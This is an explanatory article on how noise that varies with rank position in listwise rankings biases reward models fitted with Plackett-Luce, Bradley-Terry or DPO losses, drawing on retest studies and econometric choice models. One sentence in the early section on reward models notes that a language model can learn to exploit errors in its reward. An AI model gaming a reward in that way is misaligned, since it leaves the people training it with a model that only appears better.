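# Noise that varies with rank position in listwise rankings, and its effect on reward models

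## What is a listwise ranking, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A listwise ranking orders several items from best to worst. Developers of language models collect these rankings by asking a person or another model to rank several responses to the same prompt. They then use the rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is.

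The usual way of fitting a reward model to rankings treats every place in the order as equally reliable, which may be wrong. Someone who carefully chooses the best of seven answers may order the fifth and sixth almost at random. Economists, who use the same statistics on consumer surveys, have long seen that estimates often change markedly with the number of ranks used, as Yan and Yoo note in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. Careless ranking could explain this, but Yan and Yoo argue that it is not the only possible cause.

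### What a reward model is for

A language model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but does not reliably give helpful or safe answers. Developers can improve it by training it to imitate example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that good demonstrations are expensive and that there is rarely a single correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model with reinforcement learning to produce responses that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward has errors, the language model can learn to exploit them instead of improving.

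Asking for comparisons also avoids a problem with absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving such scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

The main reason to show annotators more than two responses is to save effort. An annotator has to read and understand the prompt before judging any response, and Ziegler and colleagues used four options per question to spread that effort over more responses. A complete ranking spreads it further, because ordering $K$ responses also orders each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These comparisons are not independent evidence, though. Long lists are also hard to rank, so Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled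 Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, confine their analysis to short ones and cite earlier advice to elicit preferences over no more than seven options.

### Reward plus noise

Rankers disagree with one another and with themselves, so a statistical model of rankings needs room for error. The standard choice is the random utility model. It gives each response $i$ a fixed reward $r_i$ (economists say "utility"), adds a random term, and supposes that the ranker orders the responses by the sum:

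$$u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ includes everything other than the reward that affects the judgement, such as a misread sentence or a passing mood. The model's predictions depend on the distribution of this noise. The convenient assumption is that each $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Under this distribution, the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

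The convenience comes from a change of variable. If $u_i$ is a reward plus Gumbel noise, then $e^{-u_i}$ behaves like the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random with rate $e^{r_i}$. The highest $u_i$ corresponds to the shortest wait, so ordering responses by reward plus noise amounts to noting the order in which the clocks ring. For clocks of this kind, the chance that a particular one rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. With two responses this gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

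$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

These clocks also have no memory. Once one has rung, the race among the rest starts afresh, with the same rule for who comes next. The probability of a whole ranking $i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_K$ is therefore a product of such fractions, which is the Plackett-Luce model:

$$P(i_1 \succ \dots \succ i_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{i_j}}} .$$

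Each factor represents one stage, in which the best remaining response is picked. The last response needs no stage because no other responses remain. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) traces the link between Gumbel noise and this formula to a 1977 result by Yellott. The manual for *cmrologit*, a command in the statistics package Stata, lists rank-ordered logit, Plackett-Luce and exploded logit as names for this model.

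If three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the ranker picks A first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 7.389/11.107 = 0.665$. It then picks B over C with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.731$. The correct order A, B, C thus has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$. With this much noise, a ranker gets the whole order right slightly less than half the time, even if it is equally reliable at every stage.

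| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

### Three ways to use one ranking

In practice nobody knows the rewards, so training adjusts the network until the rewards it assigns make the observed rankings as probable as possible. Developers commonly set this up in one of three ways.

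**The full likelihood** uses every factor of the Plackett-Luce formula, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the product. Suppose the network gives A, B and C the rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a ranker returns A, B, C. At the first stage, their chances of being picked are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This stage pushes A's reward up in proportion to $1-0.665=0.335$ and pushes B's and C's down in proportion to their chances. The second stage pushes B up by 0.269 and C down by the same amount. B's net push is only 0.024 upward, because it lost the first stage and won the second. The reward of a middle-ranked response comes from this kind of balance, so it depends on how much weight each stage gets. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies this likelihood to segments of simulated robot behaviour, with a vision-language model supplying the preferences.

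An analyst can also stop partway and keep only the first few factors. The number of top ranks in use is the rank depth.

**The top choice.** At a rank depth of one, only the first factor remains, and the label records which response won and nothing else. This is a best-of-$n$ comparison. Ziegler and colleagues collected their labels in this form from the start: annotators saw four responses and named the best, and the loss was minus the logarithm of

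$$\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r_i}},$$

where $b$ is the winner. Even that single pick was noisy. On two of their tasks the researchers agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The form is still in use. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models on complex instructions, reduces Plackett-Luce to its first pick and leaves the losing responses unordered.

**All pairs.** Here the ranking becomes a set of two-way comparisons, each with a Bradley-Terry loss. The best-known example is InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators first rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, then sorted all the responses to a prompt into slots running from "Rank 1 (best)" to the worst. Lists held between four and nine responses, and OpenAI's stated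 reason for ranking them was to speed up the collection of comparisons. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but training dropped them. The loss for one prompt averages over its pairs:

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $w$ is the higher-ranked response of the pair and $l$ the lower.

OpenAI at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The pairs from one list are strongly correlated, and each response appears in $K-1$ of them, so a response from a list of nine could drive eight separate updates within one pass over the data. OpenAI then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as a single batch element, which considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each response once instead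 of once per pair.

If Plackett-Luce is true, splitting a ranking into pairs loses little. The rows of the table in which A ranks above B add up to $0.486+0.179+0.066=0.731$, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1, and the other pairs match Bradley-Terry in the same way. Bradley-Terry therefore gives the right probability for each pair, but it is wrong to treat the pairs as independent. Three independent comparisons among A, B and C would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time, and no ranking can contain a cycle.

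Zhu and colleagues analyzed rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. Estimates from both the full likelihood and the all-pairs loss converge on the true reward as data accumulate, but with many rankings the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance. This result favors the full likelihood, but it assumes that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, with the same noise at each stage.

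Without that assumption, the three methods differ in more than efficiency, because they rely on the lower picks to different degrees. Splitting a ranking of nine responses into pairs gives 36 comparisons, of which 8 involve the winner and 28 are between responses that lost. In the full likelihood, seven of the eight factors describe picks made after the winner has been removed. The top-choice method ignores the order of the losing responses. If the lower picks are noisier, that noise will affect the reward by a different amount under each method, and the rewards will be biased to different degrees.

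*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps the same likelihood but replaces the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far $\pi$ can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full expression for the reward has one more term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the likelihood. Maximising the likelihood therefore trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the Plackett-Luce version on full rankings of video captions, so noise that varies with rank is a concern for these methods too.

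### Why noise passes for reward

Both formulas depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Rankings therefore don't completely determine the rewards. This ambiguity is harmless, and developers remove it by convention. For example, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

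The scale of the rewards is ambiguous as well, and here more care is needed. The standard Gumbel distribution fixes the amount of noise in advance. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from Gumbel noise with an adjustable spread $\tau$, which gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right),$$

and then set $\tau = 1$ for simplicity, as nearly everyone does. A reward gap of 1 with a noise spread of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 3 with a spread of 3. No quantity of comparisons can separate the two cases. The data reveal only the ratio of reward to noise.

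Suppose rested annotators prefer response A to response B 88% of the time, and tired annotators prefer it 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a reward gap of about 2 for the rested group and about 1 for the tired group. The responses are the same in both cases, and the fitted gap halves only because the noise has doubled.

Doubling the noise everywhere would do little damage, because all the rewards would shrink by the same factor and the responses would keep their order. Rescaling the rewards to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would also undo the shrinkage. But if the noise differs from one part of the data to another, no single rescaling can correct the rewards.

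### The stage scale

Noise that varies with rank position is one such case. To describe it, statisticians multiply the rewards at each stage $k$ by a number $\lambda_k$, the stage scale:

$$P(i_1 \succ \dots \succ i_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_k r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r_{i_j}}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1 .$$

When every $\lambda_k$ is 1, the model is Plackett-Luce. A pick is noisier than the first if its $\lambda_k$ is below 1 and more reliable if it is above 1. At 0, the ranker picks uniformly at random from the remaining responses. In the simplest interpretation, the ranker judges the remaining responses again at each stage, with new Gumbel noise of scale $1/\lambda_k$.

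Suppose the second stage has a scale of 0.5 in the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The first pick is unaffected, but the chance of picking B over C falls from 0.731 to $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, and the chance of the full correct ranking falls from 0.486 to 0.414. An analyst who looked only at second picks between B and C, and assumed a scale of 1, would estimate the reward gap between them as 0.5, when it is 1.

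We can recover $\lambda_2$, even though we can't recover the overall level of noise, because the same rewards have to account for both stages. How often B and C win at the first stage fixes the gap between their rewards in units of first-stage noise. If the second-stage picks then imply a gap half as large, $\lambda_2$ accounts for the difference. Only the starting value $\lambda_1 = 1$ is a convention. The inference depends on the noise being Gumbel at each stage, and Yan and Yoo's argument bears on that assumption.

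A low stage scale means that choices at that stage are noisier than the closeness of the rewards would explain. Suppose three responses have rewards 5, 0.2 and 0. Once the best response has been picked, Plackett-Luce with every scale equal to 1 predicts that the second pick will be the better of the remaining two only 55% of the time, because they are almost equally good. Disagreement about the lower ranks is therefore weak evidence by itself of noisier judgement.

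### Rank position and display position

When people or models rank a list of responses, "position" can mean two things. Rank position is a response's place in the finished ranking, where 1 is the best. Display position is its place in the list the ranker was given to judge.

Suppose an annotator sees four responses in the order P, Q, R, S and ranks them R, P, S, Q. Response R has display position 3 and rank position 1, and Q has display position 2 and rank position 4. If the annotator tends to favour the response shown first, P gains an advantage from its display position, regardless of its quality. If the annotator's attention flags after the first two picks, the order of S and Q becomes less reliable, wherever they appeared on the screen.

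Researchers usually guard against display effects by shuffling the samples. Ziegler and colleagues randomised the order of the samples in their final evaluations so that neither of the two models being compared could benefit from a favoured position. Over many lists, shuffling turns a systematic advantage into extra noise. It cannot make a careless third pick as reliable as a careful first one, and some of the noise it adds may affect some ranks more than others.

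## At which rank positions are people least consistent?

When people rank the same list twice, the items in the middle usually move most. Economists who fit choice models to a single round of rankings more often find that the lower picks are noisier than the first. Both findings can be right, because a retest measures how often the order changes for any reason, while a fitted model accounts for how close in value the items were.

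### The same list, ranked twice

Psychologists were collecting retest figures by rank position in the 1960s. Hollen's 1967 master's thesis at Michigan State University, *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, examined a questionnaire devised by Milton Rokeach. Students ranked twelve "terminal" values (things worth attaining, such as freedom or wisdom) and then twelve "instrumental" values (ways to behave, such as polite or courageous). Seven weeks later they ranked both lists again. The retest included 210 students for the first version of the questionnaire and 218 for the second, which replaced some of the values and added a short definition to every value.

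Overall, the rankings were only moderately stable. For the first version, the median correlation between a student's two rankings was 0.65 on each list, where 1 would mean an identical order. If every value had shifted by three places, the correlation would have been 0.62.

For each student, Hollen counted how many places the value first ranked number 1 had moved by the retest, ignoring direction, and did the same for the values ranked 2 to 12. The table gives the median move for each position.

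| First rank | Terminal, version 1 | Terminal, version 2 | Instrumental, version 1 | Instrumental, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 2.52 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.52 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
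| 9 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| 11 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.42 |

On all four lists, the values at the top and bottom moved least, and the largest moves came between ranks 5 and 7. A value can only move a whole number of places, so fractional medians must come from interpolation. By the usual method, a median move of 0.55 for the top terminal value means that just under half the students left it in first place, and a median of 0.33 for the bottom one means that about 60% left it in last place.

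Students ranked the bottom of the list about as consistently as the top. On three of the four lists, the last three values moved slightly less on average than the first three. This is some evidence against the idea that people take less care as they work down a list, because the first version's instructions closely followed the stages of the Plackett-Luce model. Students were told to pick the most important value, cross it off, look carefully at the remaining eleven, and continue in the same way. However, they may not have followed these instructions, and they were also told to check the finished order.

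One item probably exaggerates the pattern for terminal values. "Salvation" moved a median of 0.48 places in both versions, while the next most stable terminal value moved 1.56 places in the first version and 1.27 in the second. Religious students may well have ranked salvation first and others ranked it last, which would make both ends of the list more consistent. No instrumental value stood out in this way, and the curve for those lists is shallower but has the same shape.

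People can be much more consistent than Hollen's students. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* reports a study in which 211 people in Britain ranked descriptions of health states twice, about ten weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between a person's two rankings, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, had a mean of 0.90 and a median of 0.93. The same people also valued the states by saying how much of their lifespan they would give up for better health. The mean correlation for these valuations was 0.74, or 0.78 after they were converted to ranks.

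These health-state figures describe whole rankings, so they don't show at which positions the remaining disagreement occurred. They do suggest that agreement depends heavily on the items being ranked. Some of the health states were plainly worse than others, whereas nearly all of Rokeach's values appeal to most people.

*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a much smaller study, reports results for the top and bottom of the list separately. It includes repeat interviews with 21 people in Lebanon, three to four weeks after the first. All 21 ranked the card for the best health state first both times, but six changed which card they ranked last, switching between the "pits" card and one describing a severe state. With only 21 people, this is just a hint that rankings are less consistent at the bottom. Both cards also describe very poor health,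 so they may have been hard to tell apart.

### How constant noise can produce a weak middle

Hollen wrote that it would have been surprising not to find that people are more consistent at the top and bottom of a ranking. One explanation in the thesis applies even if people rank every position with equal care. If the importance of the values is roughly normally distributed, most values are close together near the average and a few are far from it at either end, so the same amount of noise reorders the middle more often.

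We can work out the size of this effect for twelve items. If we draw twelve numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and sort them, the largest is 1.63 on average and the second largest is 1.12, a gap of 0.51. The sixth and seventh average 0.10 and −0.10, a gap of 0.21. If we use these averages as the rewards of twelve items and give each item Gumbel noise with a spread of 0.25, the chance of ordering a pair correctly is $\sigma(\text{gap}/0.25)$ by the Bradley-Terry formula.

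The last column below gives the chance that two rankings put the pair in the same order, whether or not that order is correct. This is closer to what a retest measures. The calculation assumes that the noise in the two rankings is independent.

| Neighbouring items | Gap in reward | Correct order | Same order twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.51 | 89% | 80% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.32 | 78% | 66% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.26 | 74% | 61% |
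| 4 and 5 | 0.22 | 71% | 59% |
| 5 and 6 | 0.21 | 70% | 58% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.21 | 69% | 58% |

The lower half of the list mirrors the upper half. In this example the stage scale is 1 throughout, so the ranker is as reliable at the sixth pick as at the first, but the middle positions still look much less consistent.

Items at the ends of a list also look steadier because they can move in only one direction. Suppose one of the eleven pairs of neighbours, chosen at random, swaps places between two rankings. The top item belongs to one pair, so it moves with probability 1/11, while an item in the middle belongs to two pairs and moves with probability 2/11. The middle would therefore look less steady even if the gaps between items and the noise were the same throughout the list.

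This end effect depends on the moves being short, though. If students had filled in the second questionnaire at random, the item first ranked number 1 would have had a median move of 5.5 places, because it could land anywhere down to twelfth. An item first ranked sixth would have had a median move of only 3. The median move of 2.5 places in the middle of Hollen's lists is not far below the 3 expected from chance, while the moves at the ends are far below 5.5. Relative to chance, then, the middle is less consistent than the raw figures suggest, and the end effect can't account for the whole pattern.

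Hollen's second version gives some indirect support to the crowding explanation. The instrumental list became less stable, although Hollen had expected the added definitions to make the rankings more stable by settling what each word meant. Of the six instrumental values that appeared under the same name in both versions, five moved more in the second. After seeing this result, Hollen suggested that a student can read a bare word such as "clean" unfavourably, which gives them an obvious candidate for the bottom. A favourable definition would rule out that reading and bring the items closer together.

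The figures by rank fit this account fairly well. The top instrumental value moved 1.17 places in the first version and 1.16 in the second, but the median move of the bottom value rose from 0.92 to 1.42. Hollen remarked that adding "disrespectful" and "cowardly" to the list would no doubt have produced very reliable choices for the last two places. How consistently people fill the bottom places may therefore depend on whether the list contains something they clearly dislike. However, five of the twelve instrumental values also changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions.

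The closest items in a list aren't always in the middle. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) analyses how 413 doctors ranked eight life-sustaining treatments by how likely they were to withdraw them, from most to least likely. In the fitted model, which sets antibiotics at 0, blood products scored 0.99 and dialysis 0.98. The widest gap between neighbours was in the middle of the list, between antibiotics and tube feeding, which scored −0.54. With constant noise, the model predicts that doctors rank the top two treatments in either order about equally often, but put antibiotics before tube feeding 63% of the time. These are averages over many doctors, and an individual may have had firmer views. But they show that the least consistent part of a ranking can be anywhere, depending on which items are close in score.

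### Coefficients that shrink as more ranks are used

Retests alone cannot show whether people rank inconsistently because they are careless or because the items are close in reward. Analysts try to separate the two with choice models, which estimate the gaps in reward between items. In a typical survey, people rank several products described by features such as price, and each product's reward is modeled as a sum of those features, weighted by coefficients. Analysts fit the model to the first choices alone, then add the second choices, then the third, and so on down the ranking.

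If the Plackett-Luce model were correct, adding ranks would make the coefficients more precise without systematically changing their size. But if people's lower picks are noisier than the model would predict from the differences between products, the coefficients have to shrink to fit those picks.

Economists and marketing researchers have repeatedly found this kind of shrinkage. Yan and Yoo trace the finding to Chapman and Staelin (1982), who noted that each extra rank reduces sampling error by adding observations, but that lower ranks are more likely to contain random answers. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile phones. Their coefficients also fell towards zero as they added ranks, and they concluded that people took more care over their top choices. They gave no general rule for how many ranks to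 trust, because their results depended on the product and the length of the list.

In work published in 1991 and 1992, Ben-Akiva and colleagues found instability across ranks even in lists of four alternatives. Their results also suggest that something besides noise was changing. Yan and Yoo cite the 1992 work as an example of studies in which the coefficients on features shrank while the constants attached to particular alternatives sometimes grew. Extra noise alone would shrink them all by the same factor. So people may have used somewhat different criteria for their lower choices, which a single stage scale would not describe properly.

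Surveys used to value environmental goods have had the same problem. For *Valuing the Multiple Impacts of Pesticide Use in the UK*, Foster and Mourato (2000) asked people to rank versions of a "green" consumer product to value the harm pesticides do to health and wildlife. Their tests favoured the standard conditional logit, which models a single choice, over the rank-ordered logit. They examined consistency itself in *Testing for consistency in contingent ranking experiments* (2002), which Yan and Yoo group with several studies of how survey design affects the reliability of rankings. Bergland (1993), in *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings*, notes that environmental surveys of this type had typically asked people to rank a very large number of alternatives, often similar in appearance, and that people found this demanding.

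The doctors studied by Allison and Christakis are a partial exception. Allison and Christakis fitted separate scores to the early and late stages of the ranking, split between the fourth and fifth ranks. The two sets of scores differed by much more than chance would allow (chi-square 74.3 on 7 degrees of freedom). Noisier late picks should pull all the scores towards each other, but the standard deviation of the eight scores fell only from 0.810 in the early stages to 0.767 in the late ones, which gives a rough stage scale of about 0.95. Allison and Christakis thought the difference too small to support any substantive conclusion, and pointed out that the pattern would make more sense if doctors had valued one treatment, antibiotics, differently at the later stages. They also showed that lasting differences between people can look like a change between early and late picks, even when nobody's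 judgement changes.

Allowing ties may have helped here. The questionnaire let doctors give treatments the same rank, and 203 of the 413 did so at least once. A doctor with no view on the order of two treatments could tie them, whereas most surveys would have required a guess. Such guesses may account for some of the noise found at late rank positions elsewhere.

All of these inferences from shrinking coefficients depend on the assumed noise distribution, and Yan and Yoo argue that a wrong assumption can produce the same shrinkage even when rankers are perfectly consistent. So far, the choice studies establish that coefficients often shrink further down the ranking, contrary to Plackett-Luce, but not that the rankers were careless.

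### Can the middle and the bottom both be weak?

The twelve-item example can produce both inconsistent middle ranks in retests and noisy bottom ranks in fitted models, so the two findings need not conflict. Suppose noise doubles by the last stage, so that its stage scale is 0.5. The gap between the last two items is 0.51, the same as at the top, and the chance of ordering them correctly falls from 89% to 74%. That is still higher than for the sixth and seventh items, which even a fully careful ranker orders correctly only 69% of the time. A retest would therefore show the most movement in the middle, even though a fitted model that allowed for the gaps would estimate the most noise at the bottom.

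Hollen's data differ somewhat from that example, because the bottom value was about as steady as the top one. If the last pick had been twice as noisy, the bottom value should have moved noticeably more than the top one, unless the gaps between values were wider near the bottom. They could have been, and on the terminal lists salvation is an obvious candidate for a value well below the others. The thesis is therefore decent evidence that people don't stop taking care entirely at the bottom, but weaker evidence against a moderate decline in care.

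The answer therefore depends on what "least consistent" means. If it means most likely to change places, the middle positions are the best general guess for a long list with a few standout items. If it means noisier than the differences in reward would explain, the lower positions are the most likely candidates, although the doctors' rankings show that consistency doesn't always decline markedly. Noise in the second sense affects a reward model, which can learn from close comparisons without bias as long as the noise matches the model's assumptions.

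### Why might the lower picks be noisier?

The most common explanation, according to Yan and Yoo, is that ranking several things is mentally tiring, so people become fatigued or bored and give the last few places less thought. But if a person picks the best item first and works down, each choice is easier than the one before. In a list of twelve, the first pick involves comparing twelve items and the last involves only two. For this explanation to hold, fatigue would have to grow faster than the work shrinks, which seems plausible for someone on their fortieth list of the day but less so for someone ranking a single short one.

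People also have more practice choosing a favourite than ranking the remaining options. Shoppers, for example, pick one product and seldom need to decide which of the others is second worst.

Indifference should produce a different pattern of noise from fatigue. A buyer who would never consider five of the eight phones has no reason to work out their order, even with plenty of time and energy. The noise should begin where the acceptable items end, which will be at a different rank for each person, and a rest break would not reduce it. Noise from fatigue should depend more on how many picks the person has already made. Hollen's results complicate this, since a single disliked item seems to make the bottom of a list more consistent. The noise there would come from crowding, as it does in the middle of a list, when the ranker dislikes several items about equally.

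The order in which people fill in a ranking may also affect where they are least consistent. Allison and Christakis stress that picking from best to worst is only one way to picture the model, and that its assumptions don't require people to rank that way. Hollen expected one or two values at each end to stand out immediately. Someone who settles those first will reach the middle last, so any fatigue would affect the middle ranks. A model with a separate scale for each stage might then show consistency dipping in the middle stages and recovering at the end. The first version of Hollen's questionnaire told students to work down from the top, crossing values off, and the second told them to write 1, 2 and so on beside the values. Students were less consistent in the middle ranks with both versions, so the instruction made little visible difference, but nobody recorded the order the students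 followed.

Asking people directly about effort has produced inconclusive results. Hollen asked the second group how difficult they found each list and how uncertain they were of their answers. As a group, they found the instrumental list harder, felt less sure of it, and ranked it less consistently. But students who reported more difficulty or uncertainty were only slightly less stable than the others. Hollen warned that the stability scores contained too much measurement error to rule out a real connection.

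### Applying this to machine-written text

The responses that annotators rank for a reward model differ from values, phones and medical treatments because they are longer and an annotator has usually never seen them before. Part of the noise also comes from reading mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues reported agreement of about 60% for two of their tasks, but annotators were choosing the best of four responses, so the figure covers only the first stage of a ranking. If one response stands out and the other three are equally good, two people who each pick the standout about 76% of the time will agree 60% of the time. Even a perfectly careful annotator would then order the other three at random.

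Crowding in the middle should also matter less in the short lists that annotators usually see. For five ordered normal draws, the average gap is 0.67 at either end and 0.50 between the middle item and its neighbours. With the same noise as before, annotators would order those pairs correctly 94% and 88% of the time, compared with 89% and 69% in a list of twelve. The quality of real responses may not be normally distributed, though. A prompt may produce one excellent answer and four similar failures, or four good answers and one that is broken.

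A single agreement figure for whole rankings hides differences between rank positions. Human judges in machine translation contests have ranked five translations at a time, which yields ten pairs per ranking. Only four of those pairs are neighbours, and pairs far apart are much easier to order. Overall agreement could therefore be high even if the ordering at one position were nearly random. To find that position, an analyst would need agreement figures for each rank and an estimate of how close the items were in quality, preferably from people who had not produced the rankings being tested.

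Depending on the annotation procedure, the model's stages can also differ from the order in which annotators work. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response on its own before sorting all of them into ranked slots. An annotator who got tired while reading would have judged the later responses less carefully, wherever they ended up in the ranking, so errors from fatigue would have depended more on display position than on rank position. OpenAI also dropped ties from training, which probably removed some of the closest comparisons and some of the inconsistency that crowding would otherwise have caused.

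## Does the drift across ranks come from careless ranking or from the wrong noise model?

Coefficients may shrink as more ranks are used because the ranker took less care over the lower picks, or because the analyst assumed Gumbel noise when the real noise had a different distribution. The usual test cannot distinguish these causes. When transport researchers refitted the data from two real surveys assuming normal noise, most of the apparent decline disappeared in one survey, but part of it remained in the other.

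### The usual test

The test compares two fits of the same rankings. One uses a single set of coefficients at every stage, as Plackett-Luce requires. The other gives each stage its own set, as if the first picks, second picks and third picks came from separate surveys. The second fit has more freedom, so its likelihood $L_{\text{separate}}$ is always at least as high as the likelihood $L_{\text{equal}}$ of the first. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the improvement:

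$$LR = 2\left(\ln L_{\text{separate}} - \ln L_{\text{equal}}\right).$$

If the coefficients are equal, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra coefficient. With two coefficients and two stages, there are two extra coefficients, so the statistic exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. Since Chapman and Staelin, analysts have read a larger value as a sign that people chose their lower ranks differently, and some have then discarded those ranks. The comparison of doctors' early and late picks was a test of this kind.

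A variant compares the top-choice fit with the full-ranking fit. Stata's manual applies it to eight rankings of ten job applicants. The coefficient for good grades is 1.51 (standard error 1.11) in the first choices and 1.87 in the full rankings, and the test finds no significant difference ($p = 0.67$). The manual warns that such tests often have little power, and eight rankings were unlikely to reveal a subtle difference.

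With enough data, the test does detect a problem with the equal-coefficient model. Yan and Yoo argue in their 2014 paper that careless ranking need not be the cause.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

Consider a perfectly coherent ranker, who gives each response one score (its reward plus noise) and sorts by those scores without a slip. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the noise falls below $x$, and $f(x)$ its density. Suppose the winner at some stage was either B or C, and had a score of exactly $u$. For B to be the winner, B's score must land on $u$ and C's below it, so the odds that it was B are

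$$\frac{f(u-r_B)\,F(u-r_C)}{f(u-r_C)\,F(u-r_B)}.$$

Any other remaining responses must also score below $u$, but that requirement is the same whether B or C won, so it cancels and the formula holds at every stage.

For Gumbel noise, $f(x) = e^{-x}F(x)$, and the odds reduce to $e^{r_B - r_C}$, which doesn't depend on the score $u$. The second pick has a lower score than the first, but this doesn't change the odds between B and C, so Plackett-Luce can treat each stage as a fresh choice among the remaining items.

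Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that keeps the odds between two items the same at every winning score, for every pair of rewards. Suppose the noise is instead normal with the same variance as the standard Gumbel, and the rewards are 1.111 for B and 0 for C. The odds then favor B by about 2.3 to 1 at a winning score of 1, and by about 5.6 to 1 at a winning score of 3. B's advantage is therefore larger among first picks, where scores are high, than among second picks. A Plackett-Luce fit with stage scales can reproduce this difference only by making the second pick noisier, even though the ranker used the same scores throughout.

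Economists call the Gumbel property "independence of irrelevant alternatives." It means that the odds of preferring one item to another do not depend on what else is available. For rankings, Allison and Christakis explain, it also means that the odds do not depend on which items the ranker has already picked. They defend the property as a workable approximation because relaxing it makes computation hard, and they add that violations are easier to detect in rankings than in single choices.

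The property also fails when the noise in two items is correlated. Suppose B and B′ are nearly identical answers to a prompt, as two samples from one language model can be. Half the annotators prefer the approach in A, and half prefer the approach that B and B′ share. A comes first half the time and each copy a quarter of the time, so the top-choice fit puts A's reward $\ln 2 = 0.69$ above either copy's. The fit therefore predicts that when B is ranked first, A will beat B′ for second place two times in three. But the annotators who picked B first will nearly all put B′ second. This reversal can occur without any careless ranking, and no positive stage scale can produce it.

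### Three items and a ranker who makes no mistakes

Yan and Yoo keep the noise independent and change only its shape. Their example has three items, called A, B and C here, with true rewards of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The noise is uniform between −2.221 and 2.221, which gives it the same variance as standard Gumbel noise. The probabilities of the six rankings are exact multiples of 1/96.

| Ranking | Probability |
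|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44/96 |
| A, C, B | 20/96 |
| B, A, C | 20/96 |
| B, C, A | 5/96 |
| C, A, B | 5/96 |
| C, B, A | 2/96 |

A comes first in 64 cases out of 96, B in 25 and C in 7. With C's reward set to 0, the rewards from the top-choice fit approach $\ln(64/7) = 2.213$ for A and $\ln(25/7) = 1.273$ for B as data accumulate. These rewards are slightly wrong, but they reproduce the first-choice probabilities exactly.

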